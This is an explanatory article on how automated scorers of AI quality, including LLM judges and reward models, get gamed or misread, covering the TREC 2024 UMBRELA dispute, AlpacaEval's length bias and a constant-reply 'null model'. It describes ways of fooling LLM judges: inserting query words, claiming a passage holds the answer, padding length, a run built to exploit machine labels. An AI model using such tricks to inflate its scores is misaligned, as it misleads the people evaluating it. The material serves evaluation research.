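# How automated scorers of AI quality get gamed or misread

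## What an automated scorer measures and how it can mislead

Developers and researchers judge AI systems largely by automated scores, because people are too slow and too expensive to read everything a modern system produces. An *automated scorer* is a program or model that grades an AI system's output without a person judging that output. The grade may be a right-or-wrong mark on a maths answer, a number for how well a web page fits a search, or a verdict that one chatbot's reply is better than another's. Companies consult these grades when deciding which model to release, researchers cite them to support their claims, and engineers use them to train models.

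Suppose a shop runs a chatbot that answers questions about orders, and wants to know how often the chatbot solves the customer's problem. This is the *target quality*, what the evaluator wants to know. The logs do not record it, so the shop counts the conversations that end without the customer asking for a human. The count is a *proxy*, a measurable quantity used in place of the target quality. The automated scorer is a script that goes through the logs every night and marks each such conversation "resolved". The proxy is sensible, since a customer whose parcel the chatbot has traced has no reason to ask for a human. But a customer who gives up in irritation does not ask for one either, and the script marks that conversation "resolved" too.

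### The main kinds of scorer

The simplest scorers check whether an output matches a reference answer. Scorers for code run the AI system's program against a suite of tests and record whether it passes. Search evaluations usually use a *relevance score*, which rates how closely a text relates to a query, a topic or the preceding conversation. Human assessors traditionally assigned these scores, but language models can now do so too. An *LLM judge* is a large language model prompted to grade an output or pick the better of two.

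A *reward model* predicts human preference, and developers use its prediction as a training signal. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) built theirs by giving a language model an extra output that produces a single number, then training it on pairs of answers to predict which one the labeller would prefer. A *trajectory chart* plots any such score over successive turns of a conversation or successive model releases, and readers draw conclusions from the line's slope as well as its points.

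### The link from score to quality

Psychologists faced this difficulty long before AI researchers did, because they cannot measure personality directly. They use the term *construct validity* for the degree to which a test result supports claims about the thing tested. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) applies two of the classical criteria for it to benchmarks, which are sets of tasks with a scoring rule attached. By these criteria, several benchmarks of mathematical reasoning should rank models in broadly similar ways, and their scores should correlate more strongly with one another than with scores for unrelated abilities. If neither holds, the benchmarks cannot all be measuring mathematical reasoning.

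*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) examines how often people who publish benchmarks argue for this link at all. The review began with 46,114 articles from the 2018 to 2024 proceedings of six leading conferences in machine learning and language processing. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, and a language model, GPT-4o mini, screened those down to 522. Then 29 expert reviewers read the remaining articles and kept the 445 that introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark. For each one, a reviewer answered a fixed set of questions about the ability the benchmark was meant to measure, the tasks, the scoring and the claims.

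Only 53.4% of the articles presented any evidence that the benchmark measures what it is supposed to measure. Even a suggestion by the benchmark's creators that their design better captured users' intentions counted as evidence. Some articles compared the results with another benchmark of a similar ability (35.2%) or with human performance (32.4%), and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing models. Most articles defined the ability in question (78.2%), but reviewers judged nearly half of those definitions to be contested, as with "harmlessness". The most common scoring method was matching a reference answer, which 81.3% of the benchmarks used at least partly, compared with 17.1% for LLM judges and 13.0% for human ratings.

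These figures are less precise than their decimal places suggest. In a sample of 46 articles that two reviewers each coded, agreement beyond chance averaged 0.52, where 1 is perfect. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies release without peer review. It used an automated scorer to screen articles, which Bean and colleagues checked against human labels on 50 articles. The scorer reached 84% on F1, which combines how many eligible articles it found with how many of its picks were eligible. Human readers never saw any eligible article it rejected.

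Benchmark articles rarely overclaim openly, according to a count in the review's appendix. When asked whether an article's claims stayed within its own definition of the ability, reviewers answered yes 435 times and no 18 times. In nearly half the cases, though, the article doesn't argue that the score means what its name implies, and readers have to supply that argument themselves. Many researchers have complained about such problems. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) gathers around 100 publications from 2014 to 2024 whose main subject is the limitations of benchmarking.

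### Gaming and misreading

A score can mislead through gaming or misreading. *Gaming* means raising the score without a matching improvement in the quality it is meant to measure. *Misreading* means drawing a conclusion from the score that the scoring method does not support.

The shop's engineers write ten versions of the chatbot's instructions, try each for a week and keep the one with the most "resolved" conversations. The winning version happens to ask every customer for an order number, a postcode and a photograph of the receipt before it will do anything, and many customers close the window. The proxy counts those conversations as resolved, so the score goes up even though the service has got worse. This is gaming, although nobody set out to annoy the customers or fool the script. The engineers picked the version with the highest score, and part of that score came from customers who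 gave up.

A score can be misread even if the chatbot hasn't changed. A manager might see that the script marked 90% of conversations as resolved and report that 90% of customers got help. Or the manager might compare June with December and credit the chatbot with an improvement, when the shop had moved the "speak to a person" button to another page between those months. The shop needs a better scorer, or less reliance on its current one, to deal with gaming, but it may be able to correct a misreading just by making a more modest claim about the same number.

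Bean and colleagues use GSM8K, a well-known benchmark of grade-school maths problems, as their worked example and on the whole approve of it. But models do significantly worse on newly written questions of the same kind, probably because the original questions, or close variants, were in their training data. To that extent, the rise in scores over the years overstates the rise in skill. It is also a mistake to take a high score as proof of logical reasoning in general, which the questions are too narrow to test. Bean and colleagues add that, even when developers act in good faith, questions are likely to leak into training data, and a field working to improve on a popular benchmark is likely to gradually favour techniques that happen to suit it.

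### Goodhart's law and its variants

The economist Charles Goodhart described the underlying problem in a 1975 paper on British monetary policy, writing that a statistical pattern is likely to break down once policymakers put pressure on it "for control purposes". The best-known wording of Goodhart's law, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's *'Improving ratings'* (1997), a paper on the auditing of British universities, and builds on an earlier formulation by Keith Hoskin. One of Strathern's examples was the upper-second-class degree, which is less informative about a particular student the more everybody expects students to get one.

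As a slogan, Goodhart's law does not explain why a measure stops being reliable. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms, which often occur together.

In the *regressional* variant, the proxy equals the goal plus some noise, so selecting for a high proxy score selects for lucky noise as well as real quality. This happens with any inexact measure. The *extremal* variant occurs when selection pushes into a range where the usual relationship between proxy and goal no longer holds. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a wind gauge that reads too low once the wind exceeds its design range, so its readings stop predicting damage when the damage is greatest.

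Both of those can happen through selection alone. The *causal* variant requires someone to intervene, and the intervention itself weakens the link between proxy and goal. Two school tests may correlate because able pupils do well on both. A teacher who drills general test-taking skills will probably weaken that correlation, and one who alters the marks destroys it. The *adversarial* variant involves another party with its own aims. The usual example is a story, possibly untrue, that the British authorities in colonial India paid a bounty for dead cobras and people began breeding cobras to collect it.

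Answer length can cause more than one of these failures. Gao and colleagues imagine a reward model trained on examples in which longer answers were always better. Beyond the lengths in those examples, extra words stop helping but the predicted reward keeps rising, which is an extremal failure. Length might instead go with quality only because informative answers tend to be long. Padding an answer then raises the reward without adding information, which is a causal failure. Gao and colleagues had in fact seen optimised models produce very long answers where people would have preferred short ones. Only the adversarial variant requires someone with a motive to game the score, and the shop's engineers would have run into trouble even if nobody had one.

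### The best of a hundred candidates

The regressional variant is easy to calculate. Suppose each candidate output has quality Q and the scorer reports a proxy P = Q + N, where N is noise. Q and N are independent, and both follow the standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The scorer is unbiased and useful, with a correlation of about 0.71 with quality. If a developer generates 100 candidates and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, how good is that candidate?

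The largest of 100 draws from a standard normal distribution averages 2.51, according to the table in *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum*. The proxy is a sum of two independent parts with variance 1 each, so its variance is 2 and its standard deviation is √2, or about 1.41. The winner's expected proxy score is therefore 2.51 × 1.41, or about 3.5. To get from there to quality, take the formula that Gao and colleagues prove for this kind of model. With both means at zero it reads:

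E[Q | P = p] = p × Var(Q) / (Var(Q) + Var(N))

Here the two variances are equal, so the fraction is one half, and the winner's expected quality is about 1.8. The other half of the winning score is luck. Had the developer been able to choose by quality itself, the winner would have averaged 2.5. The same arithmetic for other numbers of candidates gives:

| Candidates | Expected proxy score of the winner | Expected quality of the winner | Expected quality if chosen by quality itself |
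|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 2.51 |
| 200 | 3.88 | 1.94 | 2.75 |

Choosing the candidate with the highest proxy score still helps. A random candidate has an expected quality of 0, and the winner's expected quality rises with the number of candidates. But the winner's score also overstates its quality by more, from about 1.1 points with ten candidates to 1.9 with two hundred. Anyone who reports that score as the winner's quality is misreading it, even though each score was unbiased before selection.

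A noisier scorer gives the winner a higher expected score, even though it measures quality less accurately. With three times the noise variance, the winner of 100 has an expected proxy score of about 5.0 and an expected quality of about 1.25.

The example understates the problem in one respect. Gao and colleagues point out that if regressional error were the only kind, more selection could never make quality fall, yet in their experiments with reward models quality rose at first and later fell. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that the outcome depends on the tails of the error distribution, that is, on how often very large errors occur. They call Goodhart's law *weak* where pushing the measure too far is merely useless for the true goal, and *strong* where it does harm; long tails make harm more likely. Suppose a scorer is nearly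 always close but gives an absurdly high grade to one output in ten thousand. The flaw will seldom show among 100 candidates, but a million candidates will include about a hundred with absurd grades, and the top-scoring output will be one of them.

### Measuring agreement with people

Evaluators test a scorer by comparing its output with human judgments on a sample. When the scorer gives yes-or-no verdicts, two rates describe the result. Suppose a scorer looks for chatbot replies that break a rule, and people have read 100 replies and found 10 violations. If the scorer flags 8 of those 10, its *sensitivity*, the share of real violations it flags, is 80%. If it clears 81 of the 90 compliant replies, its *specificity*, the share of compliant replies it clears, is 90%.

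Suppose a scorer catches 80% of violations and wrongly flags 10% of innocent replies. In 100 replies with 10 violations, it flags 8 real violations and 9 innocent replies. The reported violation rate is then 17% when the true rate is 10%, and more than half of the flags are false. The error is larger when violations are rare. In 1,000 replies with 10 violations, the same scorer flags 8 real violations and 99 innocent replies, for a reported rate of 10.7% against a true rate of 1%. If the developers then eliminated every violation, the reported rate would fall only to 10.0%. The raw rate is not very informative on its own, but an evaluator who has estimated both of the scorer's rates from human labels can correct it.

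Evaluators often care more about how systems rank than about single verdicts, because they want to find the best one. *Kendall's tau* measures the agreement between two rankings, from 1 when they are identical to −1 when one reverses the other. It is the number of pairs of systems that the two rankings order the same way, minus the number they order differently, divided by the total number of pairs. Suppose people rank four systems A, B, C, D and the scorer ranks them A, C, B, D. The rankings agree on five of the six pairs and disagree on one, B and C, so tau is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. Without ties, the share of pairs ordered differently is (1 − tau)/2, which here is one in six.

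A tau of 0.9 means that the two rankings disagree on 5% of pairs, or 15 of the 300 pairs among 25 systems. Those 15 could be harmless swaps between neighbours throughout the list. They could also all come from one system that people rank sixteenth and the scorer ranks first, with the other 24 in perfect order. Tau is 0.9 in both cases, but in the second the scorer is wrong about which system is best.

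## Search systems graded by a language model: the TREC 2024 relevance labels

Search researchers have scored their systems against human relevance labels for decades, so search is a good field for seeing what changes when a language model supplies the labels. The best-known evaluations take place at the Text REtrieval Conference (TREC), which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has organised since the early 1990s. TREC consists of "tracks", shared tasks in which research teams run their systems on the same queries. In 2024 the organisers of one track had both a language model and NIST's human assessors label passages, and the results started a dispute over whether the assessors were still necessary.

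### How TREC compares search systems

The 2024 track concerned retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system searches for passages and then writes an answer from them. This section covers only the search half. The organisers gave every team 301 queries and a collection of 113.5 million short web passages. The queries came from recent Bing logs and kept their misspellings ("what target stors's policies for shoplifting"). A system returned a ranked list of 100 passages for each query, and these lists together are called a *run*.

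Assessors cannot read all 113.5 million passages for each query, so TREC uses *pooling*. The organisers gather the top 20 passages from every run into one pool per query, and an assessor labels only those passages, with a grade from 0 to 3. A passage gets 0 if it has nothing to do with the query and 1 if it seems related but contains no part of an answer. It gets 2 if it contains at least a partial answer, even one that is unclear or buried in other material, and 3 if it also deals only with the query. Passages outside the pool have no label, and evaluators usually count them as non-relevant. Gienapp, Potthast and colleagues (2025) point out in *Topic-Specific Classifiers are Better Relevance Judges than Prompted LLMs* that this handicaps later systems, which may find good passages that nobody labelled.

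The target quality is usefulness to a searcher. A human grade is already a proxy for it, since the assessor did not type the query and has to guess what the searcher wanted.

To turn grades into a score, TREC commonly uses NDCG, short for normalised discounted cumulative gain. Each passage contributes its grade, divided by a number that grows with its position in the list, so that a good passage counts for less the further down it appears. In the simplest version the divisor at position *i* is log₂(*i* + 1). Suppose a pool contains three passages, and a system returns them in the order A, B, C:

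| Position | Passage | Grade | Divisor | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 2 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 2 | B | 0 | 1.58 | 0.00 |
| 3 | C | 3 | 2.00 | 1.50 |

The contributions add up to 3.50. The best possible order, C, A, B, would give 3 + 2/1.58 = 4.26. NDCG is the first total divided by the second, which here is 0.82. A perfect ranking scores 1. The "@20" in "NDCG@20" means only the first 20 positions count. A run's overall score is its average over the queries.

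### UMBRELA in the assessor's place

UMBRELA ("UMbrela is the Bing RELevance Assessor") is an open-source LLM judge for search results. It reproduces a method described by Microsoft researchers, who reported that Bing had relied on language models, together with expert human labellers, for most of its offline metrics since late 2022. UMBRELA sends OpenAI's GPT-4o one query, one passage and the 0-to-3 scale, in nearly the same wording the assessors use. The prompt tells the model to consider the intent behind the search, measure how well the passage matches it and how trustworthy the passage is, and then output a final grade without giving reasons.

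*A Large-Scale Study of Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models* (Upadhyay, Pradeep and colleagues, 2024) makes the case for UMBRELA using 77 runs from 19 teams. NIST's assessors labelled the full pools for 27 of the queries, about 332 passages per query, without seeing UMBRELA's grades. Upadhyay and colleagues ranked the runs by NDCG@20 under each set of labels. The two rankings had a Kendall's tau of 0.89, meaning they disagreed on about one pair of runs in 18. With NDCG@100, tau was 0.94.

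On other queries, Upadhyay and colleagues also tried two methods that used less human labour. In one, UMBRELA first removed the passages it graded 0, which shrank the pools by roughly 40%. In the other, assessors also saw UMBRELA's grades and corrected them. Neither method brought the ranking of runs noticeably closer to the fully manual one. They concluded that UMBRELA's labels "can replace fully manual judgments" for comparing runs.

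The individual labels agreed less well than the rankings did. On the 27 shared queries, the average pool broke down like this:

| Grade | NIST assessors | UMBRELA |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 172 | 108 |
| 1 | 73 | 115 |
| 2 | 57 | 77 |
| 3 | 27 | 33 |

UMBRELA is more lenient than the assessors at every level. It gave the top grade to 384 passages that the assessors graded 2, and to 263 that they also gave the top grade. For a query about disposing of electronic devices, UMBRELA gave the top grade to a passage on recycling batteries and light bulbs, which the assessor had graded 0. Some of the assessors' grades were odd too. For a query asking why cancer rates are higher "on the east coast", an assessor gave the top grade to a passage about people of Eastern European heritage.

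Upadhyay and colleagues report that tau averaged only 0.55 on single queries, so the 0.89 depends on errors cancelling out across queries. They also had no money or time for a second assessor on the same queries. Human assessors are known to disagree with one another, and without a measurement of how much, nobody can say whether a second person would have done better or worse than 0.89.

### Disagreement among the best systems

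Clarke and Dietz rejected the conclusion within weeks in *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment* (2024). Both had belonged to a group led by Guglielmo Faggioli that found a tau of 0.86 in 2023 with the much weaker GPT-3.5. That group had still warned against giving up human labels, and Clarke and Dietz thought a slightly higher tau was no reason to set that warning aside.

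Clarke and Dietz object partly that easy pairs raise tau. Some of the runs were much worse than the rest, and any sensible labels will put a bad run below a good one. When they dropped the bottom 15 of the 75 systems in their data, tau fell only slightly, to about 0.85. Among the 20 systems that people ranked highest, it was 0.51, which means UMBRELA and the assessors disagreed on about a quarter of the pairs. UMBRELA's top system came fifth under human labels, and the top system under human labels came sixth under UMBRELA.

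A researcher who publishes a new search method usually has to show that it beats the best existing ones, so comparisons among the top systems matter most. A high overall tau shows that UMBRELA can distinguish strong systems from weak ones. Choosing between two strong systems is much harder, so a high tau is easy to misread as evidence that UMBRELA can do that too.

The 0.51 figure has weaknesses too. Any two imperfect measures agree less when the systems they rank are close together. The figure also rests on just 27 queries and has no error bars, as Clarke and Dietz acknowledge. Upadhyay and colleagues had shown by resampling that tau rises with the number of queries, averaging 0.77 with a third of the 27 queries and 0.81 with two thirds. With a hundred human-labelled queries, agreement among the top 20 would probably be higher than 0.51. Two panels of human assessors might also have disagreed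 about the order of those 20 systems.

### A run built to exploit the labels

Clarke's team at the University of Waterloo had entered the track with uwc1, a run designed to score well under machine labels. The team took the top 20 passages from each of 15 preliminary runs and had GPT-4o grade them all. A language model then compared the passages with the highest grades two at a time. The team ordered the passages first by these comparisons and then by grade, and broke ties using their positions in the preliminary runs.

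The run uwc1 ranked 5th under UMBRELA's labels and 28th under the assessors' labels. The team was openly gaming UMBRELA to prove a point. Some of the difference could be chance, since this is one run scored on 27 queries, but the team had predicted the direction of the gap in advance, which makes chance a less plausible explanation.

Keeping an LLM judge's details secret may not protect it from gaming. To grade passages for uwc1, the team used a different prompt from UMBRELA's, taken from the 2023 study. They needed only a similar judge, which anyone can set up. Clarke and Dietz expect this approach to work even when the organisers reveal neither the prompt nor the model.

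For its other run, uwc2, the team *re-ranked* the organisers' baseline run by having a language model grade the retrieved passages and then sorting them by grade. This moved the baseline from 7th to 3rd place under UMBRELA's labels. It also rose from 9th to 4th under the assessors' labels, so in this case a technique close to the one behind uwc1 improved the search results.

Clarke and Dietz argue that grading a passage and ranking it are the same task, since both amount to predicting its relevance. Ian Soboroff of NIST, one of Upadhyay's co-authors, had already written, "Retrieval and evaluation are the same problem." Meng, Mo and colleagues later tested the idea in *Re-Rankers as Relevance Judges* (2026) by turning eight existing re-rankers into judges. These matched or beat UMBRELA's agreement with human labels in around 40% of comparisons, and did as well at ordering systems in around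 half. If a good judge is also a good ranker, every team has a reason to put one inside its system.

### What happens when every system uses the judge

Clarke and Dietz simulated that situation. They re-ranked every run from the 2024 track by UMBRELA's grades, leaving passages with equal grades in their original order. Then they scored the re-ranked runs under both sets of labels.

| Systems compared | Tau for the original runs | Tau after re-ranking |
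|---|---|---|
| Top 60 | 0.85 | 0.63 |
| Top 20 | 0.51 | 0.44 |
| Top 15 | 0.56 | 0.49 |
| Top 10 | – | 0.38 |
| Top 5 | – | −0.40 |

Among the top 60, UMBRELA and the assessors disagreed on 18% of pairs, up from 8%. Twelve systems now had an NDCG above 0.95 by UMBRELA's labels, which would leave almost no room for improvement, but between 0.68 and 0.72 by human labels.

The three passages in the earlier example show how such a gap arises. Suppose the judge grades A and C correctly but gives B, which is useless, a 3 because it repeats the words of the query. Sorting by the judge's grades produces the order B, C, A. This order gets an NDCG of exactly 1 under the judge's labels, because the same grades determine both the order and the score, but only 0.68 under human labels. Re-ranking moves an overrated passage from anywhere in a system's list to the top, where the same mistake counts as a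 success. Once systems sort their passages by the judge's grades, any remaining differences in their scores under its labels come from which passages they retrieved.

*LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (Dietz, Zendel and colleagues, 2025) compares this to using BM25, a classic formula that ranks documents by the query words they contain, to grade itself. If evaluators declared BM25's top ten documents to be the relevant ones, BM25 would have perfect precision, and no one would take the result seriously.

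The tau of −0.40 in the table compares two rankings of the top five systems. Five systems form ten pairs, and the rankings agreed on three of those pairs and reversed seven. This is too little evidence to show that UMBRELA's labels systematically favor worse systems, because a random ordering of five systems would reverse seven or more pairs 24% of the time. The result is consistent with the labels no longer providing any information about the order of the top five.

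The drop among the top 20, from 0.51 to 0.44, is also modest, and agreement there was already poor. Circularity reduced agreement mostly across the wider field, where UMBRELA had been reliable before.

The re-ranking also consistently improved the systems under the human labels, so their developers would have been right to adopt it. This differs from uwc1, which ranked higher under the machine labels than under the human ones. UMBRELA's grades are accurate enough to be worth using inside a search system, but once the systems use them, the grades no longer provide an independent check, even if no team cheats.

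The simulation is extreme in one respect, because the re-ranker and the scorer used identical grades. A real team would have to generate its own grades, which would differ somewhat from the official ones. Citing Goodhart's law, Clarke and Dietz still expect the real problem to become worse than the simulated one as developers train their systems on machine labels as well as re-ranking with them.

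### Query words in random text

Re-ranking exploits the judge's errors even if nobody knows what they are. *LLMs can be Fooled into Labelling a Document as Relevant* (Alaofi, Scholer and colleagues, 2024) looked for such errors by comparing the grades of nine language models with NIST labels from two earlier TREC tracks. The most common error was to call a useless passage relevant, and these passages often contained the query's words. Website owners have long exploited the same weakness in search engines through *keyword stuffing*, which means filling a page with terms that people search for.

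In one experiment, each of 53 queries was inserted at a random point among 100 random words from a standard collection of American English. The resulting passages were ungrammatical nonsense, so the correct grade was always 0. With the shortest of three prompts, GPT-4 graded about 26% of them (roughly 14 of the 53) "perfectly relevant". It made fewer errors when the words of the query were scattered separately through the passage, and also with the two longer prompts.

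GPT-4o, the model behind UMBRELA at TREC, was mostly not fooled by the random text. Alaofi and colleagues also took real passages on the wrong subject, which both the assessors and the model being tested had graded 0, inserted the query, and had the model grade them again. Every model made more errors on these passages than on the random text, mostly by raising the grade to 1. The researchers also tried starting a passage with a sentence claiming that it contained the exact answer. Most of the large models ignored this sentence when the rest of the passage was random text.

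The usual checks would have missed much of this. Researchers commonly validate a judge with Cohen's kappa, which measures how often two labellers agree beyond chance. By that measure, GPT-4 with the short prompt agreed with the assessors about as well as human labellers had agreed with one another in earlier studies. But an average over ordinary passages is weak evidence of how a judge handles unusual ones, and a system optimised against the judge will produce unusual ones. Alaofi and colleagues cite evidence that matching words sway human labellers too.

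### How far the labels are inflated

*When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how often language models grade passages too leniently. It tested four small open models (3 to 8 billion parameters), using a version of UMBRELA's prompt, on passages that NIST assessors had labelled for TREC in 2019 and 2020. On the 0-to-3 scale, the models graded 45% to 67% of passages higher than the assessors had, and only 5% to 12% lower. Most of the errors were small, typically a grade of 1 or 2 for a useless passage. When the models only had to label passages "relevant" or "non-relevant", they overrated 19% to 45% of them.

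Discarding the labels to which a model assigned a low probability would not have helped here. One of the models, Qwen, had an average confidence of 0.977 when it correctly called a passage relevant and 0.976 when it did so wrongly.

Yu and colleagues also separated the effect of meaning from the effect of words. They added one sentence to the front of passages that deserved a 0. For the query "do goldfish grow", one version of the sentence answered the question without using its words, saying that these orange cyprinids keep increasing in size. Another mentioned the words "goldfish" and "grow" as an example of word grouping, and a third repeated the query. Most models gave the passage with the real answer a 1 or a 2. The passage with the repeated query often got a 3, although the query answers nothing. Gemma, a Google model, gave the top grade to most passages that contained the query, while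 Qwen and Mistral were fairly resistant.

Length also affected the grades. Summaries that kept a passage's meaning received lower grades than the originals, and expanded versions of poor passages received higher ones. A search system could therefore raise its score just by favouring longer passages.

These are small models with a single prompt, and their error rates don't apply to the larger models that TREC uses. Not all models are lenient, either. *LLMs as Assessors* (Saha, Mitra and Dutta, 2026) tested several models on Wikipedia articles and found that some labeled too many relevant, while larger and more recent models labeled too few.

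### When lenient labels keep the order

Lenient labels can still be useful for comparing systems. Suppose system A returns six useful passages in its first ten and system B returns four. A lenient judge credits all the useful passages and half of the useless ones, so A scores 6 + 2 = 8 and B scores 4 + 3 = 7. Both scores are too high and A's lead has halved, but A is still ahead because the judge credits useless passages at the same rate for both systems. If all of B's useless passages repeated the query and the judge credited them all, B would beat A by 10 to 8.

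There is good evidence that a grader can disagree with people on individual labels and still rank search systems much as they do. UMBRELA reached the 0.89 at TREC despite grading more generously than the assessors. Meng and colleagues examined its labels for five earlier years of TREC and found a kappa of only 0.42 to 0.50. Yet tau was 0.85 to 0.95 for a metric that covers the first 100 results, and 0.77 to 0.87 for one that depends on the position of the first relevant result. *Can Programs Replace LLM Judges?* (2026) found that even a crude cut-off on text similarity, which agreed poorly with people on individual labels, produced a tau above 0.85.

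In the same study, however, a classifier that graded too generously raised the NDCG of every run, as in the example, but raised some more than others, which changed their order. Its tau was 0.06 to 0.09 lower than that of a more accurate method trained on the same labels. The choice of metric can also matter. In tests on Brazilian legal search, *NormasTCU* (2026) found lenient machine labels adequate for comparing systems by NDCG@10, but not by precision, the share of the first ten results that are relevant.

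The defence is weakest where the systems and the judge resemble each other. In *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants*, Balog, Metzler and Qin (2025) used Google's Gemini models to score seven rankings produced by language models and six "oracles", which the researchers made by sorting passages according to the human labels and, in five cases, adding deliberate errors. On the 2019 queries, the error-free oracle had an NDCG of 0.89 under the human labels, and the best language-model ranking had 0.75. Under Gemini 1.5 Pro's labels, the oracle had 0.86 and the language-model ranking 0.95. Gemini 1.5 Pro scored all seven language-model rankings, including those by older models outside the Gemini family, above every oracle.

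Gemini's ranking of the oracles agreed fairly well with the human ranking, with a tau of 0.60 on the 2019 queries and 0.87 on the 2020 queries. Across all the systems, including a BM25 baseline, tau was 0.08 and 0.14. The comparison is somewhat biased against Gemini because the researchers built the oracles from the same human labels used to score them, so a second human assessor would also have given them lower scores. But that doesn't explain why Gemini scored the other language models so highly. The likelier reason is that Gemini and those models make similar mistakes about relevance. Meng and colleagues saw a narrower version of this, in which every judge made from a re-ranker gave its highest scores to that re-ranker and closely related ones.

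Dietz and colleagues, who include both Clarke and one of Upadhyay's co-authors, accept UMBRELA as valid for systems that do not contain an LLM evaluator. They advise against using a judge when the same procedure, or a closely related one, may be part of a system under test. Balog and colleagues' results suggest reading "closely related" broadly. Even when the judge is unrelated to the systems under test, lenient labels shrink the gaps between systems, so the labels are safest for measuring large differences averaged over many queries.

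For the 2025 track, the organisers kept human assessors and gave them a more structured task. The assessors graded each passage by how many parts of a long, multi-part query it answered (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026, *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track*).

By 2026, an ordinary entry included the overlap that Clarke and Dietz had predicted. *DM-Lab at TREC 2026 RAG* (Irankhah, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2026) describes a search system from Yale that ranks documents partly by UMBRELA grades from two open models. It submits a document only if at least one of the models gives it a 2 or higher. The official retrieval evaluation also counted documents with an UMBRELA grade of at least 2 as relevant. But only 45.5% of the documents the system submitted counted as relevant, far below the near-perfect scores in the simulation. One probable reason is that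 the same prompt produces quite different grades with different models. In the team's tests, one of its two open models gave 76% of the pooled documents a 2 or higher, while GPT-5.5 gave 49% of them a 2 or higher.

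## Chatbot answers compared by a language model: AlpacaEval and the constant answer

TREC's assessors had a written definition for each grade. Nothing comparable exists for much of what people ask chatbots for, such as a wedding toast or advice about a difficult colleague, so evaluators often show an LLM judge two answers and ask which is better. AlpacaEval, released in 2023, uses such verdicts to rank chatbots and is meant to measure how much people would like their answers. Its developers compare its ranking with that of Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer.

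### From verdicts to a win rate

AlpacaEval has a fixed list of 805 instructions. The tested model and a baseline model, GPT-4 Turbo, answer each one. The judge, which is also GPT-4 Turbo, receives both answers in random order and outputs the probability that it prefers the tested model's answer. The *win rate* is the average of these probabilities, written as a percentage. If the probabilities were 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 on three instructions, the win rate would be 60%. The baseline scores exactly 50% against itself.

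The random order keeps either model from benefiting from its position. AlpacaEval's developers at first did not correct for length, because the people in their data also tended to prefer longer answers. Once AlpacaEval became a public leaderboard, model developers had a reason to make their models wordier. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, measured how much this could raise their scores. They gave the same models an extra instruction, either to be as concise as possible or to answer in as much detail as possible.

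| Model and prompt | Win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo, concise | 22.9% | 41.9% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, standard | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, detailed | 64.3% | 51.6% |
| GPT-4 (June 2023), concise | 9.4% | 21.6% |
| GPT-4 (June 2023), standard | 15.8% | 30.2% |
| GPT-4 (June 2023), detailed | 23.2% | 33.8% |
| Claude 2.1, concise | 9.2% | 18.2% |
| Claude 2.1, standard | 15.7% | 25.3% |
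| Claude 2.1, detailed | 24.4% | 30.3% |

GPT-4 Turbo's win rate nearly tripled when the prompt asked for detailed answers instead of concise ones. Claude 2.1 and the older GPT-4 were level under the standard prompt, but prompting only one of them for detail put it more than seven points ahead.

### Predicting the verdict at equal length

The right-hand column of the table comes from a correction that Dubois and colleagues designed. It estimates what the win rate would be if the tested model's answers were as long as the baseline's. They fit a logistic regression to the judge's verdicts:

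P(win) = logistic(model term + φ × tanh(length difference / standard deviation) + instruction term)

The logistic function turns any number into a probability, with 0 becoming 50%. The model term represents how good the tested model is compared with the baseline, and the instruction term accounts for some instructions being harder than others. The coefficient φ measures how strongly length affects this model's verdicts. The tanh function levels off, so the hundredth extra sentence has less effect than the first.

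Suppose a model's own term is −0.4, its φ is 0.8, and one of its answers is longer than the baseline's by one standard deviation. Since tanh(1) is 0.76, the length term is 0.8 × 0.76, or 0.61. Leaving the instruction term aside, the predicted chance of winning is logistic(0.21), or 55%. The correction sets the length term to zero, which lowers the prediction to logistic(−0.4), or 40%, so the model looked better than the baseline only because its answer was longer.

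On the March 2024 leaderboard, the correction moved the June 2023 GPT-4, whose answers were little more than half as long as the baseline's, up 20 places. Several open models with long answers dropped eight places, which is consistent with the suspicion that their developers had benefited from the length bias. Across 38 models, the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena rose from 0.94 to 0.98, though the improvement might be due to chance (p = 0.07).

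The length correction assumes that answers are compared fairly only at equal length, but sometimes an answer is longer because it contains more information. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* divides the win rate into "desirability", which covers qualities such as correctness and does not depend on length, and "information mass", which is the amount of information in the answer and does depend on length. In its experiments, length affected the verdicts through information mass. If so, correcting for length also removes some of the credit that a fuller answer deserves.

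The length correction also creates a new way to cheat. Dubois and colleagues took a set of GPT-4 answers and cut nearly all of them to a few characters, except those that compared well with the baseline and were about as long. The regression attributed the many losses to shortness and predicted that the model would do well at equal length. This raised the win rate from 3.7% to 25.9%. A penalty on large values of φ brought the corrected rate down to 12.2%, still more than three times the raw figure.

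### A reply that ignores the question

Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, tested how far such benchmarks could be gamed by entering a "null model", a few lines of code that return the same reply to every instruction. They assumed that people would never prefer this reply to a real answer, so its win rate should be about zero.

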